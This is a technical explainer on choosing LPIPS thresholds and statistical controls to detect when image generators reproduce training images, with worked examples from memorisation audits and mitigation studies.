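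The team used VGG, which they describe as slower but more accurate, only for a separate test on individual images, where the extra computing time was acceptable. The original LPIPS tests don't support the accuracy claim, since AlexNet scored slightly higher than VGG.

Their results also show a weakness in Nasr and colleagues' method of looking for repeated outputs. Some models generated the same new image several times even though the training set contained nothing like it. One showed a plane with a large wing that appeared in no training photograph. On CIFAR-10, these repeated new images made up about 4% of outputs at their peak. Repetition is a good reason to suspect copying, but a person still has to find the source.

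*Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) uses the same check, with AlexNet and the same two datasets. Chen and colleagues instead use LPIPS as one of several measures to compare an output with five candidates from LAION-10k, a small set of web images. They don't say which backbone they used, so their LPIPS values aren't safe to reuse as thresholds.

Audits with larger reference sets tend to use short vectors at every stage of the search. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) uses CLIP to search 1.28 million training images, and Reißinger and colleagues use it to search 12 million.

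### Checking one pair, auditing a model and testing a mitigation

Sometimes no search is needed because a person already suspects that a particular output copies a particular image, as when an artist finds a generated picture that looks like one of their paintings. Such pairs matter in court. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* describes how the artists who sued in *Andersen v. Stability AI* struggled to make some of their claims without showing that specific outputs resembled specific works.

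A low distance for a single suspected pair is stronger evidence of copying than the same distance found by searching 12 million images, because a search has more chances to turn up a coincidental match. This holds only if nobody searched for the pair beforehand, for example if the artist didn't generate 5,000 pictures and pick the closest.

The distance also needs a baseline, and random images are a poor one. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, tested 2,365 images that Stable Diffusion had not memorised, ranking each one against random images by how closely it matched the model's outputs for it. The test wrongly flagged 596 as memorised. Even without memorisation, an output from the prompt "red barn in snow" will look more like a photograph of a red barn in snow than like a random photograph. A better baseline uses other prompts and images of the same kind that the model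 is known not to have memorised.

An audit measures how often a model copies, and the rate depends heavily on the prompts. Somepalli and colleagues used random captions as prompts and found that 1.88% of outputs had an SSCD similarity above 0.5 to a training image. Nasr and colleagues used the 350,000 most duplicated training images and found only 94 images that met their much stricter pixel-distance criterion. The two results don't contradict each other, but neither gives the rate for ordinary users, who write their own prompts.

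An audit for copying should count the closest matches rather than report an average, because a few copies barely change the average. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* reports that its outputs have an average CLIP similarity of 0.850 to their nearest training images, compared with 0.890 for real photographs that were not in its training set. The paper concludes that the model is not memorising. The comparison does suggest that the model isn't copying most of the time, but if 1% of the outputs were exact copies, with a similarity of 1, they would raise the average by only about 0.0015.

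Majhi and Bagchi's test for whole models does this:

1. Take a set of training images and an equally large set of similar images that the model never saw.
2. Count the outputs that are very close to an image in each set, and subtract one count from the other.
3. Mix the two sets together, split them at random and repeat the count. Do this many times.
4. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the random ones, the model has probably copied its training images.

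The team tried this test on 24 image generators that copied essentially nothing and four that copied heavily. It detected all four with no false alarms. A looser version, which checked only whether each output's nearest neighbour was a training image, also detected all four but raised seven false alarms. The team used pixel distance, but the method works with any distance, including LPIPS.

A mitigation test compares copying before and after a change to the model or its prompts. Reißinger and colleagues found 67 captions that led Stable Diffusion 2 to produce an image with a CLIP similarity above 0.85 to a training image. They generated 75 new images from each caption with ordinary prompts and with prompts that asked for originality in various ways. The share above 0.85 was 41.4% with ordinary prompts and 9.6% with the most effective alternative, a list of step-by-step instructions. CLIP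 responds strongly to subject matter, so part of that drop could come from the longer prompts changing what the pictures showed. Running LPIPS on the same pairs would help show whether near-copies had become rarer.

Missed copies matter less when measuring the effect of a mitigation than in an audit. If a check misses half of all near-copies both before and after the mitigation, the relative reduction is still correct. The comparison is misleading if the mitigation changes how easy the copies are to detect. For example, if the model starts to mirror its copies, their LPIPS distances would rise, and the mitigation would appear to work even if the model copied just as often.

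A mitigation can also reduce copying by making the model worse at following prompts. Chen and colleagues report a copy rate of 2.6% for their training method and 7.4% for Stable Diffusion 2.1, but their method's images matched the prompts less well, with a CLIP score of 23.1 against 27.8.

How much a mitigation appears to reduce memorisation can depend on the rule for counting copies. MemBench is a benchmark of prompts known to make Stable Diffusion reproduce training images. By its threshold rule, the mitigations it covers roughly halve memorisation. Majhi and Bagchi instead compared each image with similar images that the model had not memorised, and allowed about 5% of the images they identified as memorised to be errors. By that standard, randomly altering the prompts made two-thirds of the memorised images undetectable, and adjusting the numerical form of the prompts made all of them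 undetectable.

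## How should the threshold be chosen?

No single LPIPS distance identifies copies in every case, so a threshold has to come from images like the ones under test, compared at the same settings. Researchers mainly choose one by looking for a gap in a histogram of distances, finding the value that best sorts labelled pairs into copies and non-copies, or picking the value that wrongly flags a chosen share of images known not to be copies. The histogram is the easiest method, but fixing the false-flag rate is the most useful for an audit because it works even when copies are rare.

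### Reading a gap in a histogram

If a model copies often, the distances from its outputs to their nearest training images form two peaks, one near zero for copies and one further out for new images. The threshold goes in the dip between them. Pham and colleagues set their LPIPS thresholds this way, with AlexNet as the backbone. In one example, the histogram for a model trained on 7,310 CIFAR-10 photographs had two clear peaks.

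The team repeated the procedure at every training-set size and for generators of three widths (the number of channels in the generator's first layer). Each time, they picked a value in the dip, looked at a few borderline images, and lowered the threshold if the supposed copies and non-copies looked too alike. The table gives the lowest and highest threshold in each case.

| Generator width | CIFAR-10, 32 pixels | LSUN-Church, 64 pixels |
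|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.06 to 0.15 |
| 96 | 0.015 to 0.04 | 0.10 to 0.125 |
| 128 (main results) | 0.015 to 0.035 | 0.10 to 0.12 |

In the main results, the church thresholds are about three to eight times the CIFAR-10 thresholds. Pham and colleagues attribute this to differences in visual complexity between the datasets. Image size probably matters too. A church image has four times as many pixels and more fine detail for the model to get slightly wrong, so a copy can be further from its source. Unrelated small images can also score as close because they have less detail that could differ.

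In *Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models Through Thermodynamic Singularity*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) cite that risk of false flags at low resolution as their reason for using a stricter LPIPS cut-off on CIFAR-10 (0.03) than on CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits (0.1). The CIFAR-10 value falls inside Pham and colleagues' range, which is mildly reassuring, but neither team measured how often unrelated images fall below its cut-off.

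When the threshold changes with the training-set size, some of the difference in measured copying between two models could come from the threshold. On CIFAR-10, the loosest threshold in the main results is more than twice the strictest. But this is unlikely to explain the main finding, since the smallest models mostly reproduced their training images and the largest mostly did not.

A histogram also needs plenty of copies. With 10 copies among 10,000 outputs, it shows one large peak with a few stray images to its left, and no dip where the threshold could go. One solution is to fine-tune the model on a small set of images until it copies them, as Kim and colleagues did with subsets as small as 100, and take the threshold from the resulting peak. These deliberate copies may be closer to the training images than the original model's copies are, which would make the threshold too strict.

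Kim and colleagues' results show how much a conclusion can depend on the cut-off. They tested a training penalty meant to stop a portrait model from copying, and counted the outputs whose nearest training image was within an LPIPS distance of 0.1, then repeated the count at 0.3.

| Portrait model | Within 0.1 | Within 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.00% | 0.08% |
| Fine-tuned on repeated images | 28.53% | 33.11% |
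| Fine-tuned with the penalty | 0.05% | 15.31% |

Measured at a threshold of 0.1, the penalty removes almost all the copying, but at 0.3 it removes only about half. The first row shows that the original model hardly ever produced an image within 0.3 of a training image, so most of the 15.31% are probably not chance resemblances. They may be degraded copies or new portraits based heavily on the repeated images, and someone would have to look at them to tell.

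### Searching for the best score on labelled pairs

If people have labelled pairs as copies or non-copies, a program can try every threshold and keep the one that sorts them best. Chen and colleagues did this for their detector, which combines several similarity scores and doesn't use LPIPS. On 200 copied and 1,000 non-copied pairs, accuracy peaked at a similarity threshold of 0.938. *CopyJudge* (2025) instead uses the threshold with the highest F1 score, which balances precision against recall, for each detector, including LPIPS.

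The trouble is that the best threshold depends on how many copies the labelled set contains. Let $\pi$ be the share of pairs that are copies. At distance $t$, let $f_1(t)$ be the density of copies, meaning how thickly their distances cluster there, and $f_0(t)$ the density of non-copies. Raising the threshold past $t$ gains accuracy as long as the copies there outnumber the non-copies, so the best threshold lies where the two balance:

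$$\pi f_1(t)=(1-\pi)f_0(t)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\frac{f_1(t)}{f_0(t)}=\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

In Chen and colleagues' set, one pair in six is a copy, so the ratio of non-copies to copies is 5. If one pair in 1,000 is a copy, the ratio is 999, and the threshold has to be far stricter. A threshold tuned on a set rich in copies will therefore raise too many false flags in an audit where copies are rare. Accuracy can also be misleadingly high here, because a program that flagged nothing would classify about 83% of Chen and colleagues' pairs correctly. They also chose the threshold on their test set, so its accuracy there is probably slightly inflated.

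Labelled pairs are most useful if they resemble the images under test. *FineVision* (2025), which describes an open collection of images and text for training AI models, settled on one duplicate threshold of 0.95 after trying several by hand. Charts with the same template but different numbers scored just above it, and matching hand drawings scored just below. A higher threshold would stop flagging the charts but miss more drawings, and a lower one would catch more drawings but flag more charts, so no single value suits both kinds of picture.

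*Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (Narahari, Rajendran and colleagues, 2025) deals with a similar problem in microscope images of embryos, which all look much alike. Earlier studies of varied images had treated an SSCD similarity above 0.6 as a sign of memorisation. The paper raised the cut-off to 0.85 after scoring altered real images and inspecting generated images beside their closest real ones. An LPIPS threshold taken from varied web photographs would probably also need to be stricter for embryo images.

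### Fixing the false-flag rate

Images known not to be copies are easy to find, since any photograph kept out of the training set will do as a start. These are control images, and a threshold based on them doesn't require a single labelled copy. With LPIPS, the procedure is:

1. Collect control images of the same kind as the generated ones.
2. Find each control's nearest neighbour in the reference set, using the same search, cropping and settings as for the generated images.
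3. Sort the distances from smallest to largest.
4. Choose an acceptable false-flag rate and put the threshold where that share of the controls falls below it.

With 1,000 controls and a rate of 1%, the threshold goes between the tenth and eleventh smallest distances. Searching the whole reference set for each control accounts for the set's size. This is why Dombrowski, Nützel and Kainz (2025), who fix the rate at 5% in *LCMem*, note that their threshold depends on the number of training images.

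The control images used to set the threshold have to be of the same kind as the images being tested. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) took 5,000 images from a collection of 1.85 million, found each one's nearest neighbour in the rest, and set the threshold so that 1% of the 5,000 would be flagged. According to the paper, this threshold still flags scans of different patients taken from the same angle. These scans resemble one another more than the collection's varied images do, so their false-flag rate is well above 1%.

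Duplicates among the controls cause the opposite error. If 2% of the 5,000 images had exact duplicates elsewhere in the collection, the closest 1% would all be duplicates, and the threshold would be far too strict. Someone should therefore check the closest controls for duplicates before setting the threshold.

*The limits of reconstruction fidelity and evaluation in medical image synthesis* (2026) allows more false flags. It sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the correlation between training images and their nearest validation images, and keeps it the same for every version of the model, which makes the versions comparable. But at a 5% rate, 5,000 generated X-rays would produce about 250 flags even if the model had copied nothing.

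Some studies compare whole histograms without choosing a threshold. *Pix2Pix-Hybrid* (2026), which generates pictures of crowds at the Hajj pilgrimage, compares LPIPS distances for generated images with a baseline from training images. The generated images lie further from their nearest neighbours, so the team concludes that the model isn't making near-duplicates. But the whole histogram can shift even if a few outputs are copies. The team also looked at the outputs with the smallest distances, which is a better way to find copies.

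A lower false-flag rate means more missed copies. *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* measures this for a detector that inspects prompts rather than images, using 500 normal prompts and 500 known to trigger memorised images. *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports these results:

| Normal prompts flagged | Memorised prompts flagged |
|---|---|
| 20% | 80.8% |
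| 5% | 57.8% |
| 1% | 51.8% |
| 0% | 32.2% |

Although the last row shows no false flags in 500 prompts, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or 60 in every 10,000 prompts.

Controls that are not copies can't be used to measure how many copies a threshold misses, so a checker also needs known copies. *Scalable next-scale autoregression for medical image generation across anatomical regions* (2026) makes them by applying small rotations, flips and contrast changes to real images. The same approach would show which of these changes push a copy's LPIPS distance over the threshold. It wouldn't cover every way a generative model alters what it copies.

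### How low does the false-flag rate have to be?

Suppose that an unrelated pair of images falls below the threshold once in a million comparisons. That sounds very safe, but a program that checks one generated image against a million sources makes a million comparisons. If they are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 1-e^{-1}\approx 63\%$$

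An audit of 10,000 original images would flag about 6,300 of them if the comparisons were independent. Lowering the chance of a false flag to 1% per image would require a rate of about one in 100 million per comparison. In practice many sources resemble each other, so false matches at the original rate would cluster on fewer outputs, though the average would still be one per output. Measuring each control's distance to its nearest neighbour avoids this calculation because it gives the rate per image directly.

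When copies are rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce more false flags than true ones. If 10 of 10,000 outputs are copies, a detector that catches 90% of copies and wrongly flags 1% of everything else will flag 9 copies and 0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 100 other images. Only 9 of the 109 flagged images, or about 8%, are copies. If 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs were copies, the same detector would produce 900 true flags and 90 false ones.

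An audit that reported the raw count would put the copying rate at 1.09%, more than ten times the true 0.1%. If the error rates are known, a simple correction recovers the right figure on average:

$$\text{copy rate}=\frac{\text{flag rate}-\text{false-flag rate}}{\text{recall}-\text{false-flag rate}}=\frac{0.0109-0.01}{0.9-0.01}\approx 0.001$$

But the number of false flags varies by about 10 between batches by chance alone, which is as large as the number of copies found. The correction therefore helps little at this threshold, and someone would have to look at the 109 images or choose a stricter threshold.

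*Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) shows the same effect with real photographs. Among its training images, 117,751 pairs had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, but only 776 of them showed the same lesion. The table counts the pairs at or above each cut-off.

| Similarity at least | Pairs | Share showing the same lesion | Share of the 776 found |
|---|---|---|---|
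| 0.90 | 117,751 | 0.7% | 100% |
| 0.93 | 9,494 | 4.5% | 55.0% |
| 0.95 | 639 | 35.8% | 29.5% |
| 0.965 | 115 | 93.9% | 13.9% |

Two photographs of the same lesion need not be near-copies, so these cut-offs don't apply to copying. But in copy detection too, when true matches are this rare, a threshold strict enough to make most flags correct can miss most of the matches.

### Testing a whole model

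Majhi and Bagchi argue that the hardest part of detecting memorisation is working out what scores to expect when a model has copied nothing. Their test for a whole model, described in the previous section, compares its outputs with training images and with an equal number of held-out images, then shuffles the labels "training" and "held-out" many times. Let $S$ be the excess of close matches to the training set, and $S_b$ the same quantity after shuffle number $b$. With $B$ shuffles, the test's p-value is

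$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b:S_b\ge S\}}{1+B}$$

The team usually used 199 shuffles, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/200 = 0.005. If the training and held-out sets are a random split of one pool of images, and the model copied nothing, the true labels are equivalent to another random shuffle. The chance of getting a p-value of 0.05 or less is then at most 5%, for any distance measure and any number of images.

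The researchers first tested it on CIFAR-10. A model trained on 200 images produced 401 copies among 500 outputs, and one trained on 500 images produced 103. The test gave p = 0.005 for both. Two models trained on 1,000 images produced 2 and 6 copies, and the result was not significant for either.

The count still needs a cut-off for "close". The team set it to a quarter of the median distance between a real image and its nearest real neighbour. This cut-off adapts to the dataset, but the fraction is still a choice. Moving it between 0.15 and 0.5 changed the result for three of six borderline models. The team's preferred measure adds up results over every cut-off up to the chosen one, and its result changed for two of the six.

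Comparing the outputs only with the training set is not enough, as a made-up example in the paper shows. The data are random points scattered around a centre, and the "model" produces points a little nearer the centre without seeing the training points. Its points lie unusually close to the training points, so an older test for copying gives very strong evidence of it. But they lie just as close to the held-out points, and the shuffling test finds no evidence of copying (p = 0.91). In the same way, an LPIPS threshold could wrongly flag an image model's bland, typical pictures as copies.

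Restricting the count to very close matches also makes rare copies easier to detect. When the team put 10 copies among 500 outputs of a model that copied nothing, the count detected them in all five trials at each of two noise levels. A test that only checked whether each output's nearest neighbour was a training image needed about 50 copies.

### Auditing single images

A single image has no labels to shuffle, so Majhi and Bagchi compared it with matched controls. They used MemBench, whose 3,000 prompts make Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduce particular training images. Only 61 of the source images were still online, and these accounted for 1,826 of the prompts. They generated one output per prompt and scored each source image by its median SSCD similarity to its outputs.

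Random images make poor controls because an output shares its source's subject matter even when it isn't a copy. As the previous section described, a test that used them wrongly flagged 596 of 2,365 images that the model had not memorised.

The right comparison is between a suspected image and other captioned images that the model hasn't memorised, each scored against outputs from its own caption. The team used 300 such controls with 12 outputs each. If $s_i$ is the score of suspected image $i$ and $c_1,\dots,c_N$ are the control scores, then

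$$p_i=\frac{1+\#\{j:c_j\ge s_i\}}{N+1}$$

When testing 61 images, a 5% cut-off on each p-value would give about three false positives if none were memorised. The team therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the images it selects. It sorts the p-values, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $0.05k/61$, and selects the images with the $k$ smallest p-values.

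This selected, or "certified", 36 images. At $k=36$ the p-value limit is 0.0295. An image that scores above all but seven controls has a p-value of 8/301 = 0.0266 and passes, while one with eight controls above it has a p-value of 9/301 = 0.0299 and fails. The cut-off is therefore the eighth-highest control score, an SSCD similarity of 0.179. It follows from the controls, the p-values and the 5% error limit, so nobody had to choose it.

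Building each control score from outputs drawn at random from many captions gives too many positives. The audit flagged 47 images when the team did this. Mixing captions averages away the differences between pictures, so the control scores had a spread of 0.016 instead of the correct 0.050, and measured similarities looked more unusual than they were.

MemBench's own rule flags an image if any of its outputs has an SSCD similarity above 0.5 to it. The rule flagged 39 images, 30 of which the audit also flagged. The audit flagged 6 others, and neither method flagged the remaining 16. Only one of 2,365 control outputs exceeded 0.5, so the rule should produce about one false flag over the 1,826 outputs. The 0.5 threshold therefore worked well here, but confirming that required the controls.

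Much of the disagreement comes from comparing a median with a maximum. The median is high when a prompt usually produces a copy, while the maximum is high when even one output is a copy. When the team compared the maximum scores of prompts and controls, using 12 outputs for each, the audit certified about 46 images. The maximum is the better choice for someone worried about any copy reaching a user.

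The audit needs fairly few outputs and controls. Two outputs per image were enough to certify about 37 images, and using 100 controls instead of 300 made little difference. But the audit fails when outputs are compared with the wrong source. For Stable Diffusion 2, the team matched prompts to 164 likely sources and certified none of them, although 1,184 of 1,576 outputs closely resembled some image in the set. The model was reproducing layouts that many product photographs shared, not the one photograph matched to each caption.

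### How mitigation results changed

Majhi and Bagchi also repeated the audit after applying each of MemBench's mitigations. They regenerated the controls under the same mitigation, because a change to the prompts could affect ordinary images too.

| Mitigation | Images certified, of 61 | Images flagged by the 0.5 rule | Outputs above 0.5, of 1,811 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 39 | 447 |
| Adding random word fragments to the prompt | 11 | 22 | 171 |
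| Adding random numbers to the prompt | 10 | 22 | 181 |
| Adjusting the prompt's numerical form | 0 | 21 | 73 |
| The same, more strongly | 0 | 9 | 21 |
| Drawing the model's attention away from the trigger words | 6 | 17 | 114 |

Copying declined, and the fall is steeper under the audit than under the fixed rule. All 36 certified images became less similar to their outputs under every mitigation, typically by 0.26 to 0.43, while the controls barely changed.

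However, the audit can certify no images and still miss copies. After the milder adjustment to the prompt's numerical form, 73 outputs, about one in 25, were still above 0.5. The audit no longer detects typical copying there, but a user who generated a few dozen pictures from these prompts could still get a copy.

### What carries over to LPIPS

None of these results are based on LPIPS. The main whole-model tests used pixel distance and the single-image audit used SSCD, so the 0.179 and 0.5 cut-offs can't be used as LPIPS thresholds. But the methods work with any score.

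The whole-model test requires computing the LPIPS distance from every output to every training and held-out image. With 500 outputs, 2,000 training images and 2,000 held-out images, that is two million distances. Shuffling the labels doesn't change the distances, so 199 shuffles only require recounting.

The rule of setting the cut-off at a quarter of the median spacing needs adjusting because LPIPS is a squared distance. A quarter of the straight-line distance corresponds to a sixteenth of the LPIPS value. If real images were typically an LPIPS of 0.32 from their nearest neighbours, the cut-off would be 0.02 rather than 0.08.

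Such a cut-off may catch nothing if the LPIPS distances vary too little, so it also helps to check their spread. Majhi and Bagchi found that their preferred measure failed with SSCD distances, even on prompts known to cause copying, because the SSCD distances between unrelated images were too tightly bunched. Pixel distances varied much more.

In the single-image audit, a small LPIPS distance is suspicious, so the formula counts the controls whose distance is no larger than the suspected image's. If 2 of 300 controls are at least as close, the p-value is 3/301, or about 0.01.

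LPIPS probably shares SSCD's problem with random controls. It averages over the whole frame, so two different pictures of a red barn in snow may get a low distance because they have a lot of white in the same places. The 596 errors came from SSCD, and LPIPS could produce more or fewer. Either way, matched controls deal with the problem as long as their captions and subjects are similar to those of the suspected images.

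### What to report

A threshold without its settings can't be reused or checked. A report that uses LPIPS to flag copies should give the threshold and the following details:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Backbone | AlexNet, VGG or SqueezeNet, and whether the program used the learned channel weights |
| Version | 0.0 or 0.1, and the software package |
| Resolution | The image size at comparison, and how the program cropped and resized each image |
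| Reference-set size | The number of source images, and how many candidates per output the search passed to LPIPS |
| Control images | What they show, how many there are, and why they can't be copies |
| False-flag rate | The share of controls below the threshold, counted per image and not per pair |

The controls used to measure the false-flag rate should be different from those used to choose the threshold, because a threshold set at the closest 1% of one group will always flag 1% of that group. The number of controls also limits how precisely the rate can be measured. Ten false flags among 1,000 controls are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

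With invented numbers, a full entry might read: "We flagged pairs with LPIPS below 0.12. We used the official package, version 0.1, with AlexNet and learned weights. We cropped both images to a square and resized them to 256 pixels. We compared each output with five candidates from 12 million sources. Of 2,000 held-out photographs with similar captions, 18 (0.9%) fell below the threshold."

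## When does LPIPS flag images that are not copies?

LPIPS can give two different pictures a small distance because they share a texture, a plain background or the standard layout of a medical scan. An audit of AI-generated art shows examples of the resulting false flags.

### The AI-ArtBench audit

In *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, Mukherjee and Chang checked whether two image generators, Latent Diffusion (2021) and its successor Stable Diffusion (2022), had copied human art. They used AI-ArtBench, which covers ten styles, such as Impressionism and Surrealism. It holds 60,000 human works and 125,015 pictures that the two models generated from prompts based on those works. For each style, they drew 250 human works and 250 pictures from each model, for a total of 2,500 from each source.

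They then found each generated picture's nearest neighbour among the 2,500 human works, using LPIPS, SSIM and CLIP separately. To set the thresholds, they measured how similar each human work was to its nearest neighbour in the same style and took the 99th percentile. This means 1% of human works are close enough to another human work to be flagged. If the generated pictures behaved like extra human works, each measure would flag about 25 per model by chance.

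| Measure | Stable Diffusion pictures flagged | Latent Diffusion pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0 | 0 |
| SSIM | 0 | 1 |
| LPIPS | 0 | 6 |

Mukherjee and Chang looked at all seven flagged pictures, six flagged by LPIPS and one by SSIM. Five of the LPIPS flags matched the same painting, Correggio's *The Mystic Marriage of St. Catherine*. The Correggio shows several figures in a religious scene, while the generated pictures are mostly single portraits or framed scenes, and several have the words "Renaissance Art Style" painted into them. The sixth LPIPS flag matched a generated religious scene in an ornate frame with van Dyck's portrait of Sir John Mennes, a man in armour. The SSIM flag matched a brightly coloured generated picture with a dark, muted painting by Edwin Dickinson, and its score of 0.657 was just above the threshold of 0.643.

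None of the seven is a copy. Mukherjee and Chang attribute the LPIPS flags to warm colours and soft textures that the pictures share, and conclude that the audit found no credible case of copying.

### Why were there so few flags?

The two researchers also count the low flag rate as evidence against systematic memorisation, but the rate is too low for that argument to work as stated. If each of 2,500 pictures had a 1% chance of being flagged, an audit would produce six or fewer flags about six times in a million, and none about once in 80 billion. Luck can't explain counts this low, so 1% must be the wrong rate to expect for generated pictures.

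The likely reason is that the generated pictures lie further from human works than human works lie from each other. The paper's main experiment supports this. A statistical test on CLIP vectors distinguished each model's pictures from human works in all ten styles. On the test's scale, Stable Diffusion's pictures were on average 0.84 from human works in the same style, almost as far as Art Nouveau is from Japanese ukiyo-e prints (0.86). Latent Diffusion's were 0.78 away. CLIP and LPIPS measure different things, but Latent Diffusion, the model closer to human art, also got the six LPIPS flags.

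The human baseline gives the false-flag rate for human paintings. The rate for original generated pictures is lower, and measuring it would require a control set of generated pictures known not to be copies.

A count below 25 is also a weak test. If 20 of the 2,500 pictures had been perfect copies and no others had crossed the threshold, the flag rate would have been 0.8%, still under 1%. Looking at the flagged pictures rules out such copies, and the count adds little to that check.

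The threshold may also have been strict. If the researchers pooled all ten styles, the 25 closest human works determined it, and painters sometimes repeat a scene. Monet painted water lilies repeatedly, and Mukherjee and Chang collected 200 of these paintings for a different test. Two versions of one scene are usually each other's nearest neighbour, so 13 such pairs would fill all 25 places. The threshold would then be the distance between two versions of one painting, which would produce few false flags but miss looser copies.

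The two searches also differ in size. As the paper describes them, each generated picture was compared with all 2,500 human works, while each human work was compared with only the 249 others in its style. This gave the generated pictures ten times as many chances to be flagged. Restricting them to their own style could only have raised their nearest distances, and comparing each human work with the whole set could only have tightened the threshold. Either correction would have left six flags or fewer, so the mismatch makes the low rate more striking.

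### What the audit can rule out

Neither model produced a picture that fell within the LPIPS threshold of one of the 2,500 human works and also looked like a copy of it. Finding none in 2,500 outputs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.12% for each model, counting only copies of those works that LPIPS would catch.

The human works only stand in for the training data, which the researchers did not have in full. The audit used one in 24 of the 60,000 human works in AI-ArtBench. Suppose every copy had its source among those 60,000. If a fifth of a model's 2,500 outputs were copies, the audit would have included the sources of about 21 of them, and someone would almost certainly have noticed. If 70 of the outputs were copies, there would still be about a 5% chance that the audit included none of their sources. The audit can therefore rule out frequent copying from this collection,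 but it could easily have missed a copying rate of 1% or 2%. It can't rule out even frequent copying of pictures outside the collection, which make up nearly everything the models learned from.

The five flags on one Correggio suggest grouping flags by source and comparing the outputs in each group. If several outputs match one source but look nothing like each other, the source probably has generic textures that many pictures come close to. A memorised image can also attract many outputs, but those usually look alike.

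### Texture without matching objects

LPIPS compares the mix of channel activations at each position, and in the early layers each position covers only a small patch of the image. Soft brown shading in a saint's robe may produce nearly the same mix as soft brown shading behind a portrait. If both pictures are shaded this way nearly everywhere, most positions match even though the pictures have no objects in common. The earlier finding that a measure of local texture alone scores almost as well as LPIPS on BAPPS makes this more plausible.

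The learned weights may add to the problem. In AlexNet's first layer, 51 of the 64 channels have a weight of zero. These channels add nothing to the distance directly, but they still count towards the length by which the program divides every value. Take a position with four channels and weights of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and suppose that the two pictures activate completely different channels:

| | Channel 1 (weight 1) | Channel 2 (weight 1) | Channel 3 (weight 0) | Channel 4 (weight 0) |
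|---|---|---|---|---|
| First picture | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Second picture | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Squared difference after rescaling | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Each list has length √101 ≈ 10.05. Without learned weights, the position would contribute 2, the largest possible value. With them, it contributes about 0.02. The strong activations in channels 3 and 4 make the lists longer, so dividing by length shrinks the two values that count. The difference between the lists in channels 3 and 4 has no effect because those channels have zero weight.

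This arithmetic doesn't show how often real images behave this way. The deeper layers should catch some of the difference, since 185 of the 256 channels in the fifth layer still contribute to the distance. Anyone who doubts a flag can recompute the distance without the learned weights for both the flagged pair and the control images. If the pair no longer stands out from the controls, the weights probably caused the flag.

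Two images that share a general look usually aren't very close in LPIPS distance. *Moonworks Lunara Aesthetic Dataset* (2026), which describes a dataset for training image generators, measures the distance between random pairs of 256×256 images using AlexNet. The average is 0.666 for pairs from the same category and 0.719 for pairs from different categories, a difference of about 7%. False flags come from the few pairs far below the average, which are the pairs a nearest-neighbour search finds.

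### Can a shared palette cause a flag?

Experiments on colour cast some doubt on the idea that warm palettes caused the flags. *Chroma Clues* (Uhlenbrock, Cozzolino and Riess, 2026) examines why generated images have slightly unnatural colours. Stable Diffusion's decoder, which turns the model's internal representation into pixels, was trained with LPIPS as one of the penalties. If LPIPS hardly reacts to wrong colours, this training would hardly correct them.

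To test this, they converted a photograph to a format that separates brightness from colour. They added random noise to one channel at a time, for a growing share of the pixels, converted the result back to red, green and blue, and measured its LPIPS distance from the original. In all three formats they tested (HSV, YCbCr and L\*a\*b\*), noise in the brightness channel raised the distance much more than noise in the colour channels. They describe the effect as "around magnitude 4 stronger", which probably means about four times as strong.

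In *CHROMA*, Sotelo, Gardella and Musé (2026) ran a related experiment on RAISE-1k, a collection of real photographs. They added noise too faint to see, either the same in all three channels or independent in each, and matched its strength after conversion to red, green and blue. The distances still differed, and were largest when they added the noise in YUV, a format with one brightness channel and two colour channels. Shared and independent noise gave clearly different distances in YUV but nearly the same distances in Lab, another colour format. They didn't compare brightness with colour directly, and cite earlier work by Uhlenbrock and colleagues for that result.

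If colour differences add little to the distance, matching colours can't reduce it much. That seems to contradict Mukherjee and Chang's explanation, but the experiments tested noise that changes at random from pixel to pixel, not a palette. In the brightness channel, this noise looks like grain, which edge filters readily pick up. The colours in a palette cover large areas. Filters for patches of colour could respond to them steadily across the picture, so a whole-image colour shift might affect the distance more than colour noise of the same strength.

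A stronger reason to doubt that palette was the main cause is that the threshold came from human works in the same style, and Renaissance paintings often share warm colours. If palette were all that mattered, the generated pictures would be about as close to the Correggio as ordinary Renaissance paintings are to one another, and the threshold was meant to exclude that level of similarity 99% of the time. Something else must have brought the five pictures closer. Soft texture and a similar arrangement of light and dark seem more likely, because LPIPS reacts strongly to brightness. The Dickinson flag shows that colour isn't necessary for this kind of error, because SSIM, which works on brightness, matched two pictures whose colours have almost nothing in common.

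One could test whether shared colour caused the flags by converting the six flagged pairs and all the human works to greyscale, then recomputing the distances and the threshold. If the six pairs still fall below the new threshold, shared colour did not cause the flags.

### Plain backgrounds

LPIPS can flag photographs of different products as near-copies when they share a background. If the same white background covers 95% of both frames and the products differ by 0.6 on average over the rest, the distance is roughly the share of the frame that differs times the difference there, or about 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. A photograph of a wristwatch and one of a shoe could therefore count as near-copies at the 0.1 cut-off that Kim and colleagues used for portraits.

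The same arithmetic gives the background share above which any two such photographs raise a false flag:

| Threshold | Background share that causes a false flag |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | above 95% |
| 0.1 | above 83% |
| 0.2 | above 67% |
| 0.3 | above 50% |

Real scores will be somewhat higher, because activations near the product respond to it as well as to the background. In an image 512 pixels square, a product covering 5% of the frame is about 114 pixels wide. It affects AlexNet's first-layer activations over about 6% of the frame, but fifth-layer activations, which have receptive fields 163 pixels wide, over about 29%. The background also has to be the same in both pictures for the distance to stay low. Grain in one background and pure white in the other could produce a large distance, since LPIPS gives faint detail nearly as much weight as strong detail. The worst case is therefore a catalogue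 in which someone has replaced every background with the same pure white.

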